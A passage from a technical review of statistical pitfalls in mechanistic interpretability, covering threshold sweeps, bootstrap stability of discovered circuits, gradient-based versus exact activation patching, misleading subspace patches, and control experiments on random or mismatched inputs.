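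The paper contains two threshold sweeps of this result, and they don't agree. An appendix reports that the ratio stayed between 4.0 and 4.7 at five thresholds, from a quarter of the original to four times the original. The paper calls this a 64-fold range, but it is a 16-fold range. (The dictionaries do differ in width by a factor of 64, which may explain the mistake.) The main text reports a wider sweep:

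| Threshold, relative to the original | Ratio between the largest and smallest dictionaries |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.42 |
| 0.3 | 12.26 |
| 1 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 4.43 |

The appendix reports ratios below 5 at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5. If both sweeps used the same scores, the counts would have to change very abruptly between these thresholds to produce a ratio of 12.26 at 0.3. The range of 4.0 to 4.7 is therefore not good evidence of robustness on its own.

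Sarkar and Deka decided in advance that the test would pass if the ratio was below 10 for at least four of the five thresholds. It was below 10 for only three, so they report the test as failed. They argue that signal and noise are no longer separable at the two lowest thresholds. This is plausible, especially since attribution patching agrees less well with exact patching outside the highest scores. On a sample of 1,000 features, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.84 overall but above 0.95 in the top 5%.

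At the lowest threshold, the number of important features grew by a factor of 21.42, faster than the number of active features. The claim that the number of important features grows more slowly than the number of active ones therefore holds at only four of the five thresholds. The weaker claim that it grows more slowly than the size of the dictionary holds at all five.

### Errors that survive every threshold

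Some results are stable because the selection rule guarantees them. Sarkar and Deka found exactly 328 important features in both Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, but they had set each model's threshold to select 2% of a 16,384-feature dictionary. As they acknowledge, any two models would have given the same count. The counts would also have matched at any other percentage. Their more informative test applied the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores and selected 336 features.

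Stability across thresholds is also a weak guide to causal importance. In Parekh's analysis with three settings, an edge's stability had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with an approximate measure of the effect of removing it. Part of the reason is that an edge can have only three stability scores, so there are many ties. But if the tested edges had the same mix of scores as the whole graph, a perfect ordering would still reach about 0.77, far above the observed correlation.

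The core did better as a group. Parekh patched its features with activations from a prompt that had a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift over 20 prompts was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for all the features kept by any setting. This test used exact patching, and the result supports the core as a whole, though a few strong features could account for most of the shift.

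If the measurement is biased, the bias affects the results at every threshold in a sweep. Suppose a noisy corruption method gives five irrelevant heads in the invented example a measured effect of 0.50 each. They stay in the set at every threshold up to 0.50, while nine of the ten real heads drop out at lower thresholds. The irrelevant heads would also pass on new prompts corrupted in the same way.

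The opposite error is just as persistent. ACDC, for example, missed the negative name movers at every threshold when it optimised the logit difference.

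## Testing whether the set changes with new prompts or other settings

A threshold sweep varies the cutoff, not the measured effects. Those effects depend on the prompts and on how the researcher estimates and averages them. To see how much these choices change the selected set, a researcher can repeat the whole selection on resampled prompts and under other settings.

### Why an average effect is an estimate

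A head's effect can be measured exactly for any one prompt pair, but it differs between pairs, so its average depends on which pairs the study used. Because the set includes only heads whose average is above a threshold, a small change in the average can decide whether a head is included. At a threshold of 0.03, a head that averages 0.031 is in the set, but it would be excluded if a different sample of pairs gave an average of 0.029.

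In the invented model with 144 heads, suppose that every head's average has a standard error of 0.01, including the ten heads with real effects. If only positive effects count, each head has this chance of passing:

| True effect | Threshold of 0.03 | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 or more (six heads) | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 16% | 50% |
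| 0.015 | 7% | 31% |
| None (each of 134 heads) | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Suppose two teams study this model with separate prompts. At a threshold of 0.03, they would on average agree on 7.2 heads out of the 8.5 that at least one team identifies, a Jaccard index of about 0.85. At 0.02, they would agree on 8.1 out of 15.3, an index of about 0.53. The measurements are equally precise at both thresholds, but the overlap is lower at 0.02, mainly because about three heads with no effect pass the threshold by chance in each study, and they are rarely the same three.

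### The bootstrap, step by step

A researcher with only one set of prompts can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the result would vary with others:

1. Store the effect of every component on each of the n prompt pairs.
2. Draw n pairs at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some pairs will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Average each component's effects over the drawn pairs.
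4. Apply the study's selection rule again. If the cutoff depends on the data, as a two-SD cutoff does, recalculate it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 100 times.
6. Report each component's selection frequency, which is the share of repetitions that identified it.

Like a threshold sweep, this requires no further runs of the network unless the study used a step-by-step search such as ACDC. With 100 repetitions, a frequency near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so small differences between frequencies may be due to chance.

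A selection frequency is not the probability that a component matters, because the resampled averages scatter around the measured effect, which may itself be due to chance. If a head has no true effect but its measured effect happens to be 0.02, it will pass a threshold of 0.02 in about half of the resamples but in only 2.3% of new datasets.

Resampling individual prompts also keeps the mix of sentence templates nearly constant. If 1,000 prompts come from five templates, the bootstrap measures how the set varies with other names and nouns in those templates, but not how it would change with a sixth template.

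Statisticians also use selection frequency as a selection rule in its own right. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, repeat a selection on random subsamples and keep the variables that pass often enough. If each subsample contains half of the data, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

where p is the number of variables, q is the average number selected per subsample, and π is the required frequency. With 144 heads and ten selected each time, a required frequency of 0.9 limits the expected false positives to 0.87, and a frequency of 0.6 limits them to 3.5. As *Variable selection with error control* (2011) points out, this bound gives the researcher a reason for choosing one frequency cutoff over another. But *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that the bound assumes every irrelevant variable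 has the same chance of selection. Heads whose effects vary more between prompts pass by luck more often, so patching data will rarely satisfy this exactly.

### How much effects and circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used the bootstrap to test how stable circuits are. They first used exact patching, noising each edge of GPT-2 small on each prompt for the IOI and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

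One paper concludes that an edge's causal effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". That is fair for single prompts, but averaging over many prompts removes much of the volatility. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean effect, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%. The set of selected edges will still be unstable if many edges lie within a few per cent of the cutoff, which is plausible in a network with 32,491 edges.

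To test the circuits themselves, Méloux and colleagues scored edges with EAP-IG, the gradient-averaging variant that Nikankin and colleagues also used. They used three models and added a subject–verb agreement task, in which the model chooses a singular or plural verb. They searched for circuits on 100 bootstrap datasets, on newly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

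| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
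| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages cover different tasks. For the five combinations that went through all three tests, they are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism withstands changes in the prompts better than individual edges withstand sampling noise. If sampling were the only difference, I would expect the opposite pattern, or at least no gap, because newly generated datasets contain sampling noise too. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on the IOI task, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but only 15% in the test with new datasets. The tests therefore probably differed in something else, such as the number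 of prompts or the size of the circuits.

### Changing the estimator, the averaging and the noise

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed the analysis. They compared seven circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the median circuit, a representative of the seven. On the greater-than task, the median circuit had 28 edges. The number of shared edges below is calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

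| Scoring method | How it combines prompts | Replacement activation | Edges | Shared with the median circuit | Jaccard index | Highest index possible at this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Mean | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Gradients at the two endpoints | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.571 |
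| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.821 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Mean at each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 0.848 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.607 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.357 |

The index of 0.571 reflects only a difference in size, because all 16 edges of that circuit belong to the median circuit. At 0.086, the circuits differ in which edges they include. This difference probably comes from taking the median over prompts instead of the sum, since the other settings in that row match those of the 16-edge circuit.

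On the IOI task, the lowest index was 0.071, from a nine-edge circuit that shared one edge with a six-edge median circuit. Five of the seven IOI circuits, with 3 to 12 edges, had identical error rates, each giving a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts. Circuits this small may have barely influenced the output. If so, their low overlap is weak evidence about any working mechanism.

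When the team varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the network's edges, or 1.4%. The circuits still differed a great deal, and only 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of them. According to the paper's text, seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, but its list of frequencies shows only four. The most frequent, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

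The team also corrupted prompts with random noise at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between GPT-2 small's circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. Researchers who use noise at only one amplitude therefore can't assume that they would find the same circuit at a slightly higher or lower one.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, crossed seven analysis settings for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, again with gradient-based scores. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a usable circuit, and the median Jaccard index between pairs of these circuits was 0.04. This figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and in about 47% of the pairs the difference in size alone keeps the index at or below 0.04.

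Conclusions about layers and circuit size differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits. Fixing the evaluation measure reduced this to 59.4%, while fixing the sample of prompts reduced it only to 73.1%, so a bootstrap over prompts would have missed nearly all of this variation. Comparing circuits of equal size is fairer, but 27% of those pairs still differed on whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers.

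### A minimum overlap of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should count as stable if the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets exceeds 0.8. If two circuits have k edges each and differ in s of them, the index is (k − s)/(k + s), so the same bar is much stricter for small circuits:

| Edges in each circuit | Index after swapping one edge | Swaps that keep the index above 0.8 |
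|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 111 |

The seven circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 33 edges, depending on the task. A six-edge circuit that never changes by more than one swapped edge still fails unless at least 30% of the pairs are identical. But two random sets that each contain 90% of a network's edges have an index of about 0.82 and pass.

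GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement is the only one of the eight model and task combinations in the bootstrap test to score above 0.8. Its score is perfect, but the circuit probably has only one edge, because seven of the eight settings tried on that combination gave a one-edge circuit. Reporting the circuit's size and how often each edge is selected is therefore better than relying on a fixed threshold.

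### Instability and non-identifiability

A circuit can change with the prompts even if there aren't several equally good explanations. Méloux and colleagues call this change instability, and reserve the term non-identifiability for cases in which even unlimited data couldn't determine a unique circuit. Some of the instability they observed may come from too few prompts or from errors in the gradient estimates.

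The set's stability across prompts doesn't show whether another set would work equally well. When two edges feed an OR gate, ACDC keeps whichever it tests second. If the order is fixed, it keeps the same edge on every set of prompts and the Jaccard index is 1, although the other edge would work equally well. A head with a true effect of 0.03 drops out of half of all samples at a threshold of 0.03, even if no other head could replace it. Testing more prompts would settle whether that head's effect is above or below a slightly different threshold, but not which of the OR gate's two edges to keep.

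For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around more than one value. Several competing circuits could produce this pattern, but the team acknowledges that a few edges near the cutoff could too. The word-copying experiments on Pythia suggested that different edges may also serve the same mechanism. Mahale found no sign of a shared mechanism on the IOI task, where two circuits were right on the same prompts hardly more often than expected by chance.

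### Where the variation comes from

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the variation between samples to how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in K steps, averages the gradient g over the steps, and multiplies it by the total change in the activation a. Their alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

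EAP-IG score = (a at the end − a at the start) · (1/K) · Σ g(k)

CEAP score = Σ g(k) · (a(k+1) − a(k))

An example from their proof shows the difference. Edge A's activation changes most when the output is not responding to it:

| Step | Change in A | Gradient | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

CEAP gives edge A a score of 2/3, its true contribution. EAP-IG multiplies A's total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. Edge B changes by 1 at every step with a gradient of 1/3, so it contributes 1 and scores 1 under both methods. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, even though B contributes more. The paper's EAP-IG scores are three times as high for both edges, which doesn't affect the ranking. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly whenever their contributions simply add up, but the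 proof doesn't cover edges that interact.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four models and three tasks, drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, but they weren't consistently more faithful, meaning better at reproducing the full model's behaviour. On GPT-2 XL, CEAP did better for nearly all the subject–verb templates, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive. A method that always returned the same edges would score 1 for overlap. Wu and colleagues rule this out by checking that CEAP's circuits reproduce the behaviour. They believe better scoring explains the stability, but they didn't compare the scores with exact patching, which would test this more directly.

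A method's own randomness can also change the set, and averaging can reduce this variation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.973 between 40 runs on each of 100 image classes, with 1,000 random deletions per run. The runs used different random seeds but the same data, so this figure can't be compared with overlaps between sets found with new samples of prompts.

Differences caused by wording are harder to remove by averaging. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. In one test, they ran a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent" with the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and". The full model gave the correct verb form a probability 12 percentage points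 higher than the wrong form, but the circuit gave it a probability 22 points lower.

They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. But the 30 templates fell into two groups, which could also mean that a few circuits cover most wordings. Méloux and colleagues report high overlap under paraphrasing, but this doesn't contradict the split, since they averaged over many prompts and didn't paraphrase the subject–verb task.

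Wu and colleagues also examine why one circuit can seem faithful on some prompts and very unfaithful on others. They trace the worst scores mostly to prompts where the clean and corrupted inputs give nearly the same output, because calculating the score then means dividing by a very small number. The circuit's edges stay the same across prompts while its score varies.

### How much of the evidence uses exact patching

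Méloux and colleagues used exact patching only to measure how edge effects vary between prompts, in one model and on two tasks. All their overlap figures come from gradient estimates, as do those of Mahale and of Wu and colleagues. Some of the instability may therefore disappear if researchers patch every component exactly.

Gradient estimates and exact patching may differ little on the strongest components. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found that the two methods agreed on 19 of the top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, although the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. A short list of strong heads could therefore be stable under both methods even if the order of the weaker heads is unreliable.

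Exact patching doesn't guarantee a stable set either, as the repeated ACDC searches on Pythia models showed. But ACDC tests very many edges in sequence, so its instability may not carry over to a study that patches a few hundred heads separately. None of these studies included a bootstrap of such a set of heads, although it would take almost no extra compute once the researcher had stored each head's effect on each prompt.

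## Why components that do not matter are identified

A component can pass a strict threshold, and pass it again on new prompts, without playing the role a researcher claims for it. Corrections for testing many components limit how many pass by chance, but they can't remove one whose measured effect is large, repeatable and misleading. To detect such a component, a researcher needs a control experiment that tests for the specific source of the misleading effect.

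### States the network never reaches

A patched run combines activations from two prompts, and the network may never produce them together on a single prompt.

Suppose heads A and B each output 0 or 1 and affect the answer only through neuron C in a later layer. C outputs A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and each unit of C adds 3 to the logit difference. Other components account for the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

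| Run | A | B | C | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Corrupted, with A patched | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with A and B patched | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Denoising A has an effect of (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which would pass almost any threshold. But C is inactive in both original runs, so A can't be part of why their answers differ. If A and B are never active together on this kind of prompt, testing more of these prompts will give the same wrong result. Patching A and B together reveals the error, because the effect disappears. A researcher can also record C over many ordinary runs and check whether it ever takes the value it had in the patched run.

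Grant and colleagues (2026), cited in Tanyel and Ayvaz's *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), showed that interventions can push a network's internal states off their usual distribution and activate hidden pathways. Some of these departures are harmless. If a patch moves an activation far outside its usual range but no later component responds to the change, the output stays the same. A departure is harmful when it changes the output by a route the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. A researcher therefore has to check how later components respond to a patched state, as well as measure how unusual that state is.

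### A direction that switches on a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to locate something smaller than a head or an MLP. Much evidence suggests that language models represent features as directions in an activation vector, which need not line up with single neurons. To patch a direction v, a vector of length 1, a researcher replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched activation = b + (v · a − v · b) v

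Here a is the activation in the run that supplies the patch, and b is the activation in the run that receives it.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching along a direction v can wrongly identify v as important. The patch changes the output only if the activation along v differs between the two prompts and the output responds to changes along v. If v combines two unrelated directions, it can get the first property from one and the second from the other.

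Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2 · h2 + h3

Unit 1 is disconnected, since it varies with the input but does not affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, since it is always 0 but would change the output if it weren't. Only unit 3 carries the input's effect to the output. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

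| What the patch replaces | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the two activations are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by the direction gives a patch that adds 2 to both unit 1 and unit 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if unit 3 had been patched. The difference along this direction comes from unit 1, but the output changes because the patch gives unit 2 a value that it never has in an ordinary run. The patch closes the whole gap, so no threshold would exclude it, even though replacing units 1 and 2 completely has no effect.

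Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They studied the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but is not in the published circuit. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that carries the position of the names. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it produces the intended output. They then patched between sentences with the first two names in opposite order, which should make the model prefer the wrong name.

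| What they patched at the last token | Fall in the logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| The rest of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The −8% means that patching the whole MLP slightly raised the logit difference, so the layer as a whole did not carry the signal in question. But patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference.

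The last two rows are the control. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a part that lies in those dimensions and a part that doesn't. Removing the disconnected part should make little difference if the direction really carries the signal. Here it reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. (The remaining 13.5% suggests that the other part was not completely dormant.)

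DAS also found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, where the S-inhibition heads have already added their signal. Patching along that direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, and the part that remained after a similar split still lowered it by 127.5%. The control can therefore distinguish a misleading direction from a credible one.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" argues that misleading directions probably exist in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, and that it is implausible that all of these MLPs carry the signal. The problem also affects research on editing facts. The paper shows that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to a common type of small change to the model's weights. Such an edit can therefore change the model's answer through a dormant pathway, even in a layer that never stored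 the fact.

### Is the dormant pathway an illusion?

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note. The toy network shows why there is room for dispute. Its hidden layer can equally be described by three other perpendicular directions:

| Direction | Activation in an ordinary run | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | Varies with x | Yes |
| (1, −1, 2) | Varies with x | None |
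| (−1, 1, 1) | Always 0 | Yes, if it weren't 0 |

In this description, the signal travels along (1, 1, 0), the direction that looked like an illusion, and the other two directions are the disconnected and dormant ones. Both descriptions are of the same network, so the arithmetic alone can't show which is right.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this for the toy network, but reply that in a real transformer, a similar change of description would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream that bypasses it. They also offer an equivalent reading, in which the MLP contains two directions that both carry the signal but normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them.

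The MLP may contain a dormant pathway or two pathways that cancel. In either case, patching the whole MLP does not push the model towards the wrong name. For a study that asks which components produce the behaviour in an ordinary run, it is therefore a false positive to report that this MLP passes on the position of the names.

### Training that rewards larger effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz examine a broader pattern, in which a learned direction changes the output more than the entire activation that contains it. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate causes in language models, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. It would be odd for part of an activation to contribute more than all of it, so the larger effect may not be stronger evidence, though researchers often treat it that way.

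The effects of perpendicular parts provably add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the output responds approximately linearly. In the toy network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has an effect of +4, (1, −1, 0)/√2 has an effect of −4, and unit 3 has an effect of +4. These add up to +4, the effect of patching the whole hidden layer. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

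The training objective determines whether a method searches for a component that the network uses. Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable. Training therefore continues to favour a direction with a larger effect, even after that effect exceeds anything the network produces without intervention.

Patching the whole state is a useful reference because it involves no training. At the last position after the last layer, it must have the same effect as replacing the entire input, because the output depends on nothing else. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to choose between "terrible" and "great" after a film review. The direction that DAS found with cross-entropy moved the log odds of the two words three times as far as replacing the whole input did, so the rest of the state must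 have moved them the opposite way by about twice the effect of the whole input. Across six small models, the learned direction's effect was 2.0 to 4.8 times that of the whole input.

The next experiment changed only the training objective, penalising the squared distance from the effect of the whole input instead of rewarding ever larger effects. This brought the learned effect close to the reference across fourteen models, so most of the excess effect came from the original objective.

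Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most sites, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect. A researcher who ranked sites by the effect of the direction DAS learned could therefore identify sites that pass on nothing relevant in an ordinary run.

An excess alone doesn't prove the location is wrong. Makelov and colleagues' credible direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole residual stream at that point lowered it by 123.6%. The direction's effect counts as inflated under Tanyel and Ayvaz's definition, but the whole-state patch confirms that the signal passes through that location. Patching ordinary heads, which involves no training, can produce the same pattern. In Munigety's rerun of the IOI search, head 9.9 scored slightly above 1 while head 10.7 had the opposite effect.

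Whole-state patching can also wrongly rule out a site that has an effect only in combination with another, like an input to an AND gate. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patch each site together with one other region of the same layer and use the larger of the two effects as the reference.

### Real effects with the wrong explanation

A patch can also show that an entire component has a real effect, even if the researcher misunderstands what the component does. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) describes how this could happen when a prompt contains contradictory examples.

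In one task, the model sees equations such as "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8", "7 ? 2 = 5" and "9 ? 4 = 13", and must solve "6 ? 3". Three of the examples show addition and one shows subtraction. Across the tasks and models tested, a single wrong example reduced accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points.

Suppose a researcher wants to find the heads that resolve this conflict. The clean prompt has four examples of addition. An early head extracts information from the examples, and later heads use it to select a rule. If the researcher inserts the early head's clean activation into the conflicting run, the later heads no longer receive any sign of subtraction and the model answers 9. The early head gets a high score even though it doesn't resolve the conflict, because the patch removed the conflict before it reached the later heads.

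Jiao and colleagues expect this to produce "systematic false positives", and give this as their reason for not using activation patching to find these later heads. They argue this in one paragraph and don't test it with a patching experiment, so their argument explains how the error can arise but not how often it does.

Researchers calculated how much each head directly raises the logit of the correct rule relative to the wrong one, and how far this preference falls when one example is wrong. Disabling the early heads most sensitive to the wrong example reduced this fall in the leading late heads more than disabling random heads did. A late head may therefore score highly because it passes on confusion from earlier heads, so the measure doesn't fully separate the heads' roles.

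Disabling heads doesn't settle the matter, because removing either kind can improve performance. In Qwen3-0.6B, disabling the five leading late heads improved performance on conflicting prompts by 10.3% relative to the unaltered model, while disabling five random heads lowered it by 0.9%. In Llama-3.2-3B, doing the same with five leading late heads improved performance by only 0.9%, which is within the margin of error.

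A better patching experiment would use conflicting examples in both runs. The researcher could take activations from a run on a conflicting prompt that the model answers correctly and insert them into the run on a similar conflicting prompt that it answers wrongly. Both runs would then contain much the same information about whether the examples disagree, so patching would trace differences in how the model handles the disagreement.

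A patch can also help at a layer that isn't the one that needs fixing. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) studied questions that models answer correctly but get wrong once typing errors or similar noise are added. They inserted clean hidden states into the noisy run one layer at a time. Patching rescued the most answers in the early layers of Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the two models in their main comparison where it worked most reliably.

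Labiosa and colleagues then trained small add-on modules, called adapters, to repair the damage at different depths. On multi-step maths problems, the layers their diagnostics had flagged were the most harmful places for an adapter. They found that an early adapter disturbs every layer after it, even when the input is clean. Restoring an early clean state works because it stops the noise from spreading, so its success doesn't show that the early layers had malfunctioned.

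### Findings in networks that never learned the task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis indicated brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons.

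The paper applies the same idea to neural networks, arguing that a method that reports a mechanism in a network with random weights can produce findings when no mechanism exists. It demonstrates this with 300 film reviews and an untrained BERT, a language model that represents whole sentences. Some patterns in the model's activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe trained on those activations predicts the review's sentiment better than chance.

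Neither result involves a causal intervention. The correlations are individually weak and, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's success shows only that random activations still contain information about the words.

The paper relies on earlier work for causal methods. Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, including for networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that causal abstraction, which compares a network's internal states with the steps of a proposed algorithm, can also produce explanations for random networks. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote the same group's suggestion that a trained mapping between network and algorithm "may also 'learn the task'". In that case, the researcher's mapping performs part of the computation.

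These cases involve a search over many explanations or a trained mapping, so they don't show how often simple patching of whole heads misleads in an untrained network. But even simple patching can give high scores in such a network, because differences between prompts still reach the output. Suppose an untrained model has a logit difference of 0.03 in the clean run and −0.01 in the corrupted run. If patching a head raises the corrupted run's difference to 0.01, the normalised effect is 0.5, although the logit difference changed by only 0.02. Patching the final state at the last position scores 1 in any transformer, trained or not, as long as the clean and corrupted logit differences aren't equal.

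A researcher should report the raw effects and check that the model can do the task. To test the method, they can run the whole procedure, including training any directions and choosing the threshold, on a network with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests variations such as randomising only one block of layers or using an early training checkpoint. The paper calls this test "a low bar". A finding that appears only in the trained network depends on something the network learned, but another explanation may fit that network just as well.

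### What to insert, and where

Three other controls keep the trained network and change one part of the patching experiment:

| Control | What changes | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random activations in the selected heads | The content of the patch | That any disturbance of these heads would have the same effect |
| Activations from a mismatched prompt in the selected heads | The information in the patch | That the heads carry only details of one prompt |
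| The original type of patch in random heads | The location | That any set of heads of this size would have the same effect |

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses the second and third of these to study how models learn abstract rules from examples. Under the rule ABA, the model has to repeat the first of two arbitrary words, and under ABB, the second. Wessel took the outputs of selected heads from a prompt with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with one example or none. The random control used the same number of heads, drawn from outside the circuit. The table shows accuracy on the ABA rule over 200 prompts.

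| Model | Examples in the patched prompt | No patch | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | None | 1.0% | 56.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2-2B | One | 16.5% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 2.5% | 72.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | One | 59.5% | 94.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | None | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | One | 27.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% |

The large differences are good evidence that the location matters. But about 90% of heads have scores near zero in the search that selected the circuit, so a random set from outside it is a weak baseline. The comparison also supports only the circuit as a whole, not each head in it.

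The conclusion a mismatched prompt supports depends on which features are mismatched. Wessel tested one group of heads with activations from prompts that followed the same rule but used entirely different words. When the patched prompt contained no examples, accuracy on ABA was 35.5% with matching words and 38.5% with different words in Llama, and 31.0% and 23.0% in Gemma. The Llama result supports Wessel's claim that these heads carry the rule, but it would count against a claim that they carry particular words.

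She also inserted activations from prompts with the other rule. Given the same pair of words, the model then answered with the first word when the patch came from an ABA prompt and the second when it came from an ABB prompt. A general disturbance of the heads can't easily explain why the answer follows the donor prompt's rule.

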